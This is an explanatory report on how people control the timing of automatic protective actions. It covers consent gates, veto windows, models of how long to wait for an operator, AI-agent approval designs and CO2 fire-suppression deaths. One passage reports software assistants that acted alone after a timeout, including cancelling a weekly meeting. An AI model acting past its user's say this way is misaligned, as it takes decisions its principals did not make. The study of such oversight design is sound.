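# Human control over when automated systems and AI agents intervene in physical processes

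## What it means for a person to control the timing of an automatic action

Automatic protection systems detect a dangerous condition in a machine, vehicle or plant and act on it without a person starting the action. They stop presses, brake trains, shut down reactors and flood burning rooms with gas. Safety rules determine whether such a system acts as soon as it detects danger or first gives a warning and waits so that someone can stop the action.

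Automatic safety systems differ greatly in how soon they should act. A guarded metal-stamping press must stop as soon as a hand comes near the die. No person controls the timing of that stop, because the die would come down before anyone could decide. A carbon dioxide fire-suppression system in a room where people work must wait until they have left, even though the fire grows in the meantime, because the gas that puts out the fire can also kill anyone still in the room.

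### Demands, safe states and false alarms

A *protective action* is one that a machine takes to prevent or limit harm, such as stopping, braking, shutting down or discharging a fire-suppression gas. A *demand* is a condition in the process that requires such an action. For example, a hand near the die of a press is a demand, and stopping the press is the protective action.

It is useful to distinguish a demand from a protective action because either can occur without the other. The protection has failed if a demand occurs and no protective action follows. A protective action without a real demand is a *spurious action*, such as when dust drifts into a smoke detector and the room fills with extinguishing gas.

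The harm from a spurious action varies widely. A press that stops unnecessarily loses a few seconds of production, while a fire-suppression gas system that discharges by mistake may kill someone. Much of the case for involving a person is that they can prevent such harm by looking at the room and seeing that nothing is burning. That reason mostly disappears where false alarms do almost no harm.

A *safe state* is a condition in which a process no longer threatens harm. A press reaches one by stopping. An aircraft in flight cannot, and a train that stops inside a burning tunnel may be worse off than one that keeps going. Stopping when in doubt is therefore a bad rule for aircraft, though a good one for presses, and any rule about timing has to start from the kind of process it governs.

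### The timing chain

Before the danger from a demand ends, a sensor must detect the demand, an alarm must alert a person, the person must decide, the machine must act, and the action must take effect. Each step takes time. The *time budget* is the time from the start of a demand to the last moment at which starting the protective action still prevents the harm.

Suppose a tank begins to overfill and will spill 60 seconds later. The level sensor takes 5 seconds to register the problem, and the inlet valve takes 10 seconds to close. The valve therefore has to start closing by second 50, which is the end of the time budget. The sensor has already used the first 5 seconds. A person can have at most the remaining 45:

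$$t_\text{person} \le t_\text{harm} - t_\text{detect} - t_\text{effect} = 60 - 5 - 10 = 45 \text{ seconds}$$

Between the sensor's signal and the command to the valve, the operator has those 45 seconds to hear the alarm, get to the panel, read it, decide and press a button. An operator who needs 20 seconds to walk back to the panel has 25 left for the rest. If the operator answers 50 seconds after the alarm, at second 55, the valve shuts at second 65, when the tank has been spilling for 5 seconds.

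The operator has only the time that the equipment does not use. If the sensor fouls and takes 20 seconds instead of 5, the operator has 30 seconds instead of 45. If the valve also sticks and takes 25 seconds to close, the operator has only 15. A panel countdown set when the plant was new will still show 45 seconds.

Some processes move too fast for a person to intervene. A hand can reach a press die before an onlooker can react, so a safeguard that relies on a person to act after the hand is detected cannot work. People can still control such a machine, but only through decisions they make before it needs to act.

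The 45 seconds are also a maximum, not a recommended wait. How long a designer should make the system wait within that limit is a separate calculation, which depends on how fast the harm grows and how often the alarm is false.

### Ways for a person to get in between

A *human gate* is any rule or device that lets a person delay, permit, cancel or block an automatic action. Engineers have built many, and they differ mainly in what the person has to do and when.

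With a *consent gate*, the machine does not act until a person approves, so the tank's valve stays open until the operator presses "close". With a *veto window*, the machine acts unless a person cancels within a limited time. The alarm sounds at second 5, a countdown runs, and the valve closes at second 50 unless someone has pressed "cancel".

A *hold* suspends the action only while a person keeps pressing a button. Someone who sees a colleague still inside a room can hold back the gas, and the sequence continues when that person releases the button. Unlike a cancel button, which needs only one press, a hold lapses if the person leaves, loses consciousness or changes their mind.

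The remaining gates take effect before a demand exists. A *lockout* is physical isolation that makes an action impossible while people are exposed to it. For example, the worker inside the danger zone carries the key to a padlock that holds a valve closed. While the valve is properly closed and locked, neither an alarm nor a software fault can release the gas, but the gas will not be released in a real fire either.

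*Muting* is the temporary automatic suspension of a protective function under defined conditions. For example, a light beam that stops a machine when something crosses it may be muted for the few seconds a loaded pallet takes to pass through, then reactivate automatically. People control the timing in advance by defining those conditions. In a *bypass*, a person deliberately disables a protective function, for instance to test a sensor without shutting down the plant. Muting ends when its conditions no longer hold, but a bypass without a timer lasts until someone remembers to end it.

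The word "suppression" causes confusion in this field because it can mean either putting out a fire or switching off a protection. In this report, "fire suppression" always means putting out a fire, and "muting" or "bypass" means switching off a protection.

### What happens when nobody answers

A consent gate and a veto window can look identical on a control panel, with the same alarm, countdown and buttons. They differ in their *default on silence*, which is what the system does when the person asked does not answer. Without an answer, the machine does not act under a consent gate but does act under a veto window. For example, if the operator of the overfilling tank is away, the tank spills under a consent gate, whereas the machine closes the valve under a veto window.

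What a system does when the operator does not respond matters more than what the system is called. If a panel has "approve" and "cancel" buttons but closes the valve anyway when a countdown runs out, it gives the operator a veto window, even if its makers describe it as an approval system. The "approve" button only lets the operator close the valve before the countdown ends.

"Does not act" also needs a definition, and designers of software for AI agents have recently had to specify one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines these agents as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and take actions in some environment. The *AI agents* discussed here decide on actions and carry them out through equipment that changes a physical process.

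Consent gates are common in such software. The handler that Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* documents, part of a toolkit for building agents, pauses the agent before it calls an outside tool. If the call is already on an allowed or trusted list it goes ahead. Otherwise a person approves it or the handler cancels it. For the case in which no answer comes at all, the published designs diverge:

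- In *Right to History* (2026), which describes a control layer that checks an agent's actions before they run, a timeout counts as a rejection, provided that somebody has configured a timeout.
- *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) leaves the choice to the organisation that runs the agent. A request that times out either ends there or stays pending.
- *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent on a long task that notifies a person by email and resumes when approval comes, with no deadline in the description.

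When a request stays pending, the facts may have changed by the time a person approves it. *Right to History* partly addresses this with a design in which the software checks the action again after approval, since the agent's permissions may have changed during the wait. In a plant, this second check would have to cover levels, temperatures and pressures, because an approval given when a tank was half full means little once the tank is full.

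All of these defaults treat inaction as the cautious choice. That is sensible for the actions their designers mostly had in mind, such as sending messages, deleting files and moving money. It also works for one industrial example in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, the restart of a safety-critical process, because the process stays stopped if nobody answers the request. But it fails when the action is protective. A plant that copied "timeout means rejection" into its shutdown logic would keep running through an emergency if the supervisor had not looked at a screen.

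*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says an agent should turn to a person when its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, when the action is irreversible, or when the cost exceeds a set limit. This rule also omits how long the process can wait for the person's answer.

### Levels of automation

The distinction between approving and vetoing predates all of this software. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms, and set out a ten-level scale for dividing work between person and computer. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restated the scale in the form that most later writers use. The levels, in paraphrase, are as follows.

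| Level | What the computer does | Human gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts alone | No automatic action to gate |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | No automatic action to gate |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No automatic action to gate |
| 4 | Recommends one option | No automatic action to gate |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Consent gate |
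| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Veto window |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | None |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | None |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own logic calls for it | None |
| 10 | Acts and disregards the person | None |

For an operator who has fallen asleep, the move from level 5 to level 6 is the biggest step on the scale, because at level 6 doing nothing permits the action instead of preventing it. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the system tells the operator afterwards.

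The scale is less useful for describing timing. Level 6 requires a limited period for the veto but does not specify its length, so a system with a 2-second window and one with a 30-minute window are both at level 6. Few people could read an alarm, understand it and cancel the action within 2 seconds, so in practice the first system operates at level 7. The scale also has no level for holds, lockouts, muting or bypasses.

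A system can also have several levels of automation at once. Parasuraman and colleagues separated four stages of work (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out), each of which can be automated to a different degree. The tank's level sensor may run without human involvement, while the operator must approve the choice of which valve to close. Calling the whole installation "level 5" would hide that the operator depends entirely on the sensor to learn that there is anything to approve.

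Replying to another researcher, Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models like these scales may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can differ from what happens in real plants. It therefore seems better to use the levels to state what a rule permits, and to use other evidence, such as accident records and trials with operators, to learn what people do under it.

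The scales are nevertheless still in use. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) connects the undersea scale to the levels of driving automation and then to AI agents. It adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, who sort agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. At the approver level, the agent acts alone except for consequential actions, which in effect go through a consent gate. The observer can read the logs but has only an emergency switch that stops everything the agent is doing, and none of the five levels provides a veto window.

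Developers mostly ship consent gates. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026 and found that 15 pause for a person's approval while running. They report that one request to reorganise software can set off dozens of approval prompts, and that people stop reading them. They compare this to web browsers, where users clicked through more than 90% of security warnings. The systems are mostly coding and office tools, but the same problem would arise with plant controllers.

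The remedies also have drawbacks. An "always allow" button bypasses the prompt for every later action of the same kind, with no end date. Another remedy is to confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it may act freely. Wang and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic, the developer of the coding agent Claude Code, that sandboxing cut approval prompts by 84%. But a sandbox protects people only if its boundaries are right, and a valve on a real tank is outside any sandbox. If an operator approves everything without reading it, the consent gate only adds a delay, which still counts against the time budget.

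## How long to wait for a person's answer

Within the time budget, each extra second of waiting lets a real fire or leak grow, but it also gives a person more time to call off a false alarm. A small model can illustrate this tradeoff, but its numbers are invented and it is not a method for setting countdowns on real equipment.

### What one more second costs

An alarm sounds at time zero. With probability $p$ the demand is real, and by time $t$ it has done harm $H(t)$, in whatever unit the owner counts losses. With probability $1-p$ nothing is wrong, and a spurious action would cause a loss of $C$. A person investigating the alarm, if they have not yet answered, does so at rate $r$ per second, and their answer is always right. The machine acts at once if the person confirms the demand and does nothing if they dismiss it.

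Suppose nobody has answered by time $t$, and the machine can act now or a second later. The extra second saves $C$ if the alarm is false and the person happens to answer within that second. It adds harm $H'(t)$, the rate at which harm is growing, if the demand is real. Waiting therefore pays while

$$(1-p)\,C\,r > p\,H'(t)$$

In an example where $p = 0.2$, four alarms in five are false. If $C = 10$ and $r = 0.05$, the person takes 20 seconds to answer on average, and the left side is $0.8 \times 10 \times 0.05 = 0.4$. If harm is $H(t) = 0.02t^2$, it grows at a rate of $0.04t$, and the right side is $0.2 \times 0.04t = 0.008t$. The two sides are equal at $t = 50$, so the machine should act if the person has not answered after 50 seconds.

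Waiting 50 seconds can be reasonable even though a real fire has by then done 50 units of harm, five times as much as a spurious action would. Silences that long are rare, because the person has answered by then in about 92% of cases. The harm already done also can't be undone, so the rule compares only the harm that another second of waiting would add with the harm it might prevent.

If alarms are mostly real, with $p = 0.8$, the wait shrinks to about 3 seconds. If nobody is there to answer, as in a control room that is empty at night, $r$ is zero and there is no reason to wait, because the fire grows during the countdown.

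How long to wait also depends on how the harm grows over time. When harm grows at a constant rate, neither side of the inequality changes with time, so the machine should either act at once or wait for as long as it takes. In the case of the overfilling tank, delay does no harm until the time budget runs out, so the machine should wait until shortly before then, leaving some margin for faulty equipment.

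### Why slower people justify a shorter wait

Halving $r$ to 0.025, an average answer time of 40 seconds, cuts the best wait from 50 seconds to 25, though most people would expect a slower person to need a longer wait. The harm from each extra second grows as the machine waits, and the only benefit of that second is the chance that an answer arrives during it. Halving $r$ halves that chance but leaves the harm unchanged, so the harm outweighs the benefit sooner.

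The average cost per alarm shows how much this matters:

| How long the machine waits | Average answer in 20 seconds | Average answer in 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 25 seconds | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| 50 seconds | 2.9 | 6.8 |
| Until someone answers | 3.2 | 12.8 |

The bottom row is a consent gate. It is only slightly worse than the best veto window with the faster person, but worse than having no human gate with the slower one. A designer who observed only alert operators might wrongly conclude that it hardly matters what the system does when nobody answers.

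The model assumes that an answer is as likely in the first second as in any later one, which is wrong for an operator who must first walk to the panel. Suppose the walk takes 20 seconds and the operator then answers at the original rate of 0.05. The average loss from a 50-second wait is then 7.3, still slightly better than acting at once. With a 30-second walk it is 10.4, and the machine should not wait. As the walk gets longer, the best wait stays at 50 seconds until acting at once becomes better, and then drops straight to zero.

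How long to wait also depends on which buttons the panel has. If there is only a "cancel" button, a person who sees a real fire has nothing to press, so silence is evidence that the fire is real. With the original numbers, 19 seconds without a cancellation raise the probability of a real demand from 20% to about 39%, and the machine should act at that point. An "approve" button makes a 50-second countdown acceptable because the person can end the wait early in a real emergency.

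### When the action endangers people who are leaving

So far $C$ has been a fixed cost that falls only on false alarms. Where the protective action can itself kill, as with an extinguishing gas, $C$ depends on how many people are still inside. It falls as they leave, and it is paid in true alarms as well as false ones, because the gas is no less deadly when the fire is real. Each second of waiting then brings the fall in $C$ as a benefit, whatever the state of the alarm:

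$$(1-p)\,C(t)\,r + |C'(t)| > p\,H'(t)$$

Suppose the danger to the people in a room starts at 100 and falls by 2 a second until the room is empty at second 50. Even if there is nobody at the panel to ask ($r = 0$) and the fire is certain ($p = 1$), the machine should wait until the room is empty, because harm from the fire grows at $0.04t$, which only reaches 2 at second 50. This is the reasoning behind an evacuation period before a carbon dioxide discharge.

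The formula gives a terrible result if one person collapses on the way out. $C$ stops falling while it is still high, so waiting longer gains nothing and the formula calls for releasing the gas with that person still inside. This happens because the formula only determines when to act and assumes that acting is worth doing sooner or later. With someone still inside, the designer has to compare acting with not acting at all, and a hold or a lockout serves that purpose better than a longer countdown.

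### When the person answers wrongly

People sometimes dismiss real alarms and confirm false ones. Let $a$ be the share of real alarms that the person dismisses, $b$ the share of false alarms that the person confirms, and $L$ the extra harm when a real demand goes unprotected. Waiting now pays while

$$r\,\big[(1-p)(1-b)\,C - p\,a\,L\big] > p\,H'(t)$$

With $L$ at 400 and the other numbers unchanged, the best wait falls from 50 seconds to 25 if the person dismisses one real alarm in twenty. If they dismiss one in ten, the bracket falls to zero and the machine should not wait for them at all. A faster response would not change this, because the person would still be wrong just as often.

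Someone who approves every request unread has $b = 1$, and the answers save nothing.

In a plant, $a$ is hard to measure because real emergencies are rare and people in a drill know that something is about to happen. It is also the number that matters most when $L$ is large.

### Who should decide to reject a take-off

The best-known analysis of this kind concerns an aircraft that has an engine failure on the runway during take-off. The pilot must either abandon the take-off or take off and make an emergency landing. The standard rule is to stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1 and to continue if it is at or above it. V1 depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions.

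The rule is simple, but the pilot has only a second or two to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and begin to close the throttles. A blown tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms like those of an engine failure (Inagaki, 2003, *Adaptive Automation*). Aborting unnecessarily is also dangerous. According to Inagaki's original paper on the problem, inappropriate rejected take-offs end in overruns every year.

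Inagaki built a probability model of the moment after the alert. The sensor may give a false alert. The pilot may judge it correctly, misjudge it, or hesitate and be unable to say either way. Wrong and late decisions carry costs that vary with the situation. He then compared the expected loss with the pilot in charge and with the computer in charge, and found that neither should always have the decision:

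- Well below V1, the pilot should decide.
- Almost at V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate.
- Between those speeds, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

In the waiting model, a hesitating pilot has an $r$ close to zero over the second that remains, while the cost of delay climbs steeply as the runway runs out. The result is a proof based on assumed probabilities and costs, not a finding from flights, and its general form does not give the speed at which authority should pass. It does show that if the aim is to lose as few aircraft as possible, always giving the human the final say can be the wrong rule.

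Cockpits show "Engine failure", which means stop before V1 and go after it, so the pilot must work out which applies under pressure. Inagaki concluded that a pilot who is to keep authority throughout needs a display that reads "Go" or "Abort". But in experiments in 1999, Inagaki, Takae and Moray found that better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as they were when authority passed between people and automation.

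Other laboratory experiments that Inagaki reviews had more mixed results. In one multitask experiment, people managed resources more efficiently if they chose when to hand a tracking task to the computer. Another found that the computer should start the hand-over when workload might jump without warning. In a third, tired people were less likely to switch on the automation even when they were supposed to, which counts against any rule that relies on operators to know when they need help.

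In a later lecture, *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, Inagaki (2005) proposed that designers consider how well trained the operators are and how little time the task leaves them. Training corresponds roughly to the quality and speed of the operators' answers, and the time available corresponds roughly to the growth of harm.

### Faults in simulated plants

People usually have more time to answer in a process plant than on a runway. Inagaki names process control as another field for automation that changes who is in charge, and cites Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000), who studied trust and self-confidence in people managing faults under time pressure. *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (Itoh, Inagaki and Moray, 1999) starts from the problem that such automation may be necessary for safety but unacceptable to the people who work with it. It analyses how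 far subjects trusted automation that can take over a decision when time is short. Trust matters to the waiting model because an operator who distrusts the machine may cancel a correct action.

Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki (2001) compared a consent gate, a veto window and fully automatic action in a computer simulation, which Inagaki also describes. The simulated emergency was a ruptured steam-generator tube in a pressurised-water reactor, and one step was to close a valve to stop coolant flowing through a particular pipe. They ran the sequence many times, varying the reliability of the operators and the automation.

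The veto window gave the shortest expected time to finish the sequence. Automatic action, with the operator informed afterwards, gave the lowest mental workload. The consent gate was not the best on either measure. The operators were simulated too, so the results depend on assumptions about how people behave and don't show what a real control-room crew would do.

### Handing a decision over and taking it back

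A veto window is one plan for handling a person's silence, in which the system asks, waits, and acts if no answer comes. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) developed a general theory of such plans in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* after their own software waited the wrong length of time.

A research group used software assistants, each called Friday, to reschedule meetings and order lunch. An early version learned from examples when to leave a decision to its user, but then waited indefinitely for a reply, which left colleagues sitting in meeting rooms. The researchers added a five-minute time-out, after which Friday decided for itself. One assistant then mistakenly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time-out expired. Another, following a rule it had learned, delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

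Their model gives each possible decision-maker a quality of decision and a probability of answering over time, and charges a cost for delay. In a worked version, the user's decisions have quality $\beta$, the agent's have quality $\alpha$, the user answers at rate $\rho$, and the cost of waiting is an exponential function $W(t)$. Differentiating their formula for "ask the user, then let the agent decide at time $T$" shows that the agent should keep waiting while

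$$\rho\,(\beta - \alpha) > W'(T)$$

This has the same form as the rule for alarms. The difference $\beta - \alpha$ is the value of getting a person's answer over acting without it, and it equals $(1-p)C$ in the alarm model.

The comparison explains why a fixed five-minute limit failed. The limit works tolerably when the agent decides about as well as the user, but when the user's decision is ten times better, it forces a bad decision too early. It also doesn't account for where the user is. Scerri and colleagues estimated that people took an average of five minutes to answer at their workstations and an hour by handheld device.

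For a small meeting with the user in the office, the agent's deciding alone scored 14.8 in the model, asking and later taking the decision back scored 41.9, and waiting without limit scored minus 277. For a large meeting where the user was a passive participant and away from the department, asking first scored 14.6, the same as not asking, because a timely answer was so unlikely that the best wait was practically zero.

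They also proved that an agent that was right to ask should wait indefinitely if the harm from waiting does not accelerate and the person remains equally likely to answer. A time-out therefore needs a reason, such as accelerating harm or the possibility that the person has left.

Another option is to slow the harm down while waiting. Friday could postpone the meeting by 15 minutes to allow more time for an answer. In the model, this helped most when the chance of a reply was moderate, because extra time is unnecessary if the person is very likely to answer and goes unused if they are very unlikely to. A plant could similarly throttle the tank's inlet while the operator checks the level. In the alarm model, halving the growth of harm doubles the best wait, from 50 seconds to 100.

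Ten people used the revised assistants between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. None of the earlier serious mistakes recurred. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the users belonged to a research group at the developers' own institute, there was no comparison group, and a mishandled meeting does little harm. The model also assumed that users' answers were correct, so it can't be used to identify when a person's answer would be worse than no answer. It also treats each decision separately, although people are less likely to answer any one request promptly when they receive several at once.

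A more recent paper, *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, proposes that increasing support in reversible steps will work better than abruptly transferring control, unless harm is so near that immediate action is needed. It calls for experiments that vary urgency, the reliability of the automation and who has authority, which are close to the quantities in the waiting model. The paper does not report results for these proposals. Designers also have little official guidance. A review by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found relatively few guidelines for dividing functions between operators and automation that adapts to them.

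### What false alarms do to the answer

The waiting model treats $p$ and $r$ as separate numbers, but in practice a system's false alarms change how people respond to it. Abe, Itoh and Tanaka found in *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems* that false alarms reduced drivers' trust in a warning system and made them slower to brake. When a machine waits for a person's answer, slower reactions lower $r$.

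Research on decision aids suggests the same. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites research in which people with highly reliable aids were both faster and more accurate than people with less reliable ones. It also cites an estimate that an aid whose reliability is below roughly 70 to 75% can leave people worse off than no aid. That figure is not a minimum for $p$, because this kind of reliability usually counts correct silences as well as correct alarms. An alarm for a rare event can therefore score very well even if four out of five of its alerts are false.

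People's answers may become less accurate without becoming slower. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) examined people who had to resolve conflicts that the automation had missed. For each unit by which their workload rose above their own usual level, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve the conflict. For fatigue, the figure was 1.40. Neither workload nor fatigue predicted how quickly they responded. The study concerns missed events, not false alarms, but it suggests that measuring response time alone is not enough to test a countdown, because $r$ may look acceptable while the share of wrong answers rises.

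Because $p$ and $r$ are linked, an increase in false alarms can shorten the best wait instead of lengthening it. Suppose the sensors deteriorate until nine alarms in ten are false, so that $p$ falls from 0.2 to 0.1. If people still answer in 20 seconds on average, the best wait rises from 50 seconds to about 112, since there are more false alarms to catch. If the extra false alarms slow people to an average of 100 seconds, the best wait falls to about 22. An engineer who lengthens the countdown because of complaints about false alarms could therefore make a real fire worse, and would do better to repair the sensors.

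## Carbon dioxide fire suppression in rooms where people work

Carbon dioxide is useful against fires where water would do damage. The gas does not conduct electricity, leaves nothing to clean up and spreads into corners that a jet of water would miss. Owners install it in switchgear rooms, printing presses, paint stores and ships' engine rooms. A *local application* system sprays the gas onto one machine, and the insurer AXA XL points out that people nearby only need to move far enough away. A *total flooding* system fills the whole room, so everyone has to leave before the gas arrives.

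### Why the gas can kill

In the 1990s many owners were replacing halon, an extinguishing gas that damages the ozone layer. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was concerned that people used to halon would not know how dangerous carbon dioxide was. EPA's *Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant* gives both the concentrations that harm people and those that put out fires:

| Share of carbon dioxide in the air | Effect or use |
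|---|---|
| 4 to 7% | Headache, laboured breathing, disturbed sight and hearing |
| 7 to 10% | Unconsciousness within a few minutes to an hour |
| 10 to 15% | Unconsciousness and severe muscle twitching within several minutes |
| Above 17% | Convulsions, coma and death within a minute |
| 34% | Lowest design concentration for flooding a room, enough for burning methane or acetone |
| 75% | Design concentration for burning hydrogen |

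Even the weakest flooding system produces twice the concentration that kills within a minute. A designer can't make the system safe by using less gas, because the fire would keep burning.

Carbon dioxide kills by depressing the central nervous system, and it makes a person unconscious within seconds. Extra oxygen would not prevent this. In *Examining the Risks of Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant*, a survey presented at a conference in May 1998, Skaggs notes that air with 25 to 30% carbon dioxide still contains enough oxygen to keep a person alive. The only way to protect people in the room is to keep them and the gas apart, either by giving them time to leave or by making the discharge impossible while they are inside.

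### From the first detector to the discharge

A common arrangement in the United States has two separate circuits of smoke detectors, with neighbouring detectors on different circuits. The sequence then runs as follows:

1. A detector on one circuit senses smoke. Alarms sound in the room and throughout the building, and the fire department receives a signal. No gas flows yet.
2. A detector on the other circuit also senses smoke. The system closes the ventilation dampers and fire doors, sounds a discharge alarm and starts a countdown, which the installer can set to anything from zero to 60 seconds.
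3. The countdown ends and the gas discharges.

The second detector guards against spurious discharges, because dust in a single detector can't release the gas. In the waiting model, it raises the probability $p$ that the demand is real before the countdown begins. The interval between the two detections also gives people some extra warning, but designers can't rely on it because a fast fire may trip both circuits almost at once. The dampers must close before the discharge because moving air would feed the fire and carry the gas away. If someone pulls a manual release station, the system skips the detectors and starts the alarms, the shutdown and the countdown.

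The countdown before a carbon dioxide discharge gives people time to leave the room. On many systems nobody can cancel it, and the system releases the gas even if someone is still inside.

### Reaching the door in 20 or 30 seconds

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) is a US body whose standards many authorities adopt as law. By the late 1990s, its carbon dioxide standard, NFPA 12, called for a delay long enough for people to evacuate in the worst case, with drills or dry runs to find out how long they take to leave.

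The time a person needs is roughly the time to react plus the time to walk:

$$t_\text{leave} = t_\text{react} + \frac{d}{v}$$

Suppose a worker is 24 metres from the door through the aisles, takes 10 seconds to recognise the alarm and put down a tool, and walks at 1.2 metres a second. These numbers are invented, like those in the waiting model. The worker needs $10 + 24/1.2 = 30$ seconds to get out, so a 30-second delay is just long enough. With a 20-second delay, the worker is only halfway to the door when the gas arrives.

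If the lights are out or equipment blocks the aisle, the walking speed might halve. The worker then needs 50 seconds. The longest distance from which anyone could get out in time would be:

| Conditions | 20-second delay | 30-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, lit aisle | 12 metres | 24 metres |
| Dark or cluttered aisle | 6 metres | 12 metres |

A worker who is a few seconds late may not get out. According to EPA, once the discharge begins, people can barely see, the noise is loud, and the gas soon disorients them.

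The fire keeps growing during the delay. Suppose it has burned for 60 seconds when the second detector trips, and its size increases with the square of time. It will be 1.8 times as large after a 20-second delay, 2.25 times after 30 seconds and 3.4 times after 50. The closed dampers may slow it somewhat. In a room of electrical cabinets, the extra 20 seconds for a dark aisle might mean losing more equipment, which is worth accepting to save a life. In a store of flammable liquid, the same delay might let the fire get out of control.

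### The Idaho laboratory accident

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Type A Accident Investigation Board Report* (1998) describes an accident on 28 July 1998 in Building 648, an electrical building at a US government laboratory in Idaho. Thirteen workers were switching off the building's power to prepare for maintenance. A shed next to the building held 55 cylinders, each containing 100 pounds of carbon dioxide.

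At a briefing that afternoon, an operator asked whether the crew needed to remove the electric control heads, which open the cylinders. Removing them would have physically separated the fire panel from the gas. The operator was told that disabling the release in the panel's software would prevent any discharge. The crew disabled it at 5:44 p.m. and relied on this bypass as if it were a lockout.

Soon after 6 p.m. operators began opening eight circuit breakers, about ten seconds apart. Within seconds of the last one, without any alarm, the workers heard a hiss and then a whoosh, and the room turned completely white. The carbon dioxide concentration reached about 50%.

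Eight people escaped, most of them by feeling their way along the switchgear to a door that happened to be open because lighting cables ran through it. Five lost consciousness inside. One of them had run the other way, failed to find the exit in the fog and put his hand through a wired-glass window.

The laboratory had moved the building's breathing apparatus to an emergency centre in 1993, partly to save money. The maintenance work had also cut power to the centre, so its garage door would not open, and the door's hand-operated chain did not work either. Colleagues held their breath, went into the building without apparatus and brought out three of the five. Teams with breathing apparatus brought out the last two after the fire department arrived at 6:25 p.m. One of them, an electrician, died on the way to hospital.

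The system had two delays that together should have given about 55 seconds of warning. The first was a 30-second countdown in the panel's software, with an alarm, before the panel sent its signal to the control heads. The second was mechanical, a small pressure tank with a narrow outlet in the pipe, which held the gas back for another 25 seconds after the cylinders opened.

Both warnings failed. Opening a breaker disturbed the panel's power supply, and the disturbance activated the control heads directly. The software had not detected a fire, so it never started the 30-second alarm. The gas then entered the pipe, where pressure switches should have set off a second alarm. The original 1971 design included these switches, but someone deleted them from the drawings and nobody installed them. The contractor left them out again when it replaced the fire panel in 1997.

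According to the investigators, the mechanical delay did hold back the gas, but no alarm sounded during it. A breaker before the last one in the sequence triggered the release, and the crew kept opening breakers for about 25 seconds while the gas was already in the pipe. When the investigators repeated the procedure in August with the gas disconnected, the control heads fired on the first attempt, but again no alarm sounded and the panel's log recorded nothing. The 25-second figure still came from the delay device's design at that point, because nobody had bench-tested the device.

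The investigators presume that 25 seconds of warning would have let everyone escape unhurt, which may be optimistic. A person who took 10 seconds to react could cover 18 metres of clear aisle in the remaining 15, but this room was dim and equipment stood in the way. The workers had never held an evacuation drill, and in interviews they variously described the alarm as a buzzer, a bell and a siren. A lockout would not have required them to escape in time.

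### What the contractor disputed

Lockheed Martin Idaho Technologies, which ran the laboratory, published its own findings a year later. The company had an interest in the result, but it also did far more testing. The Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory's *Review of the Code Compliance, Design, and Installation* (1999) traces the discharge to a defect in the fire panel. When mains power failed, the voltage to the panel's processor briefly fell too low before the batteries took over. While the voltage was low, the processor produced stray signals, some of which matched the command to release the gas.

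In more than 1,000 tests of disconnecting the power, control heads fired more than 30 times. The panel in Building 648 had gone through ten such disconnections in the previous 16 months without trouble, but that was weak evidence that disconnecting it was safe. If the panel misfired at the rate seen in the tests, about 3%, it would still get through ten disconnections in a row roughly three times in four.

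Two testing organisations had approved the panel. The committee responsible for the US fire alarm code had also considered the risk that a power failure could release the gas. It rejected a proposal for further prohibitions because it thought the existing code and laboratory tests were adequate.

The investigators held that the rules required a lockout, but the contractor disagreed. It argued that the US workplace rule on isolating hazardous energy covers the equipment that people are servicing, and the crew was working on the switchgear, not on the carbon dioxide system. It added that NFPA 12 required a lockout only when people unfamiliar with the system were present, and that this crew was familiar with it. It also denied that the code required the missing pressure switch.

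Even if the contractor read the rules correctly, the accident is a reason to change them, because knowing how a system works does not protect anyone from a voltage drop in its control panel. The panel's manufacturer told the investigators that the "disable" function does not physically open the circuit and is not a lockout. The laboratory's 1982 procedure required workers to remove the control heads before maintenance that could release the gas, but according to the U.S. Department of Energy, the crew did not use it.

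### The locked vault in New York

In Idaho, an electrical disturbance released the gas. In the vault of a New York securities firm, a person released it, probably while trying to call for help. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) describes the death in its bulletin *Total Flooding Carbon Dioxide (CO2) Fire Extinguishing System*.

An account administrator was working overtime in a part of the vault that opened only with a swipe card. At 7:10 p.m. a security guard without a card looked through a small window, apparently saw nobody, and locked the vault. The administrator apparently tried and failed to call for help on a telephone inside, then pulled a manual fire alarm at about 7:35 p.m. The alarm sounded, carbon dioxide discharged immediately, and the administrator died.

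The designers had built the system so that pulling the alarm handle with the vault door open sounded the alarm but released no gas until the door closed. An employee who saw a fire was supposed to pull the handle, walk out and shut the door. The employer explained that the handle was inside so that nobody could release the gas from outside while others were in the vault.

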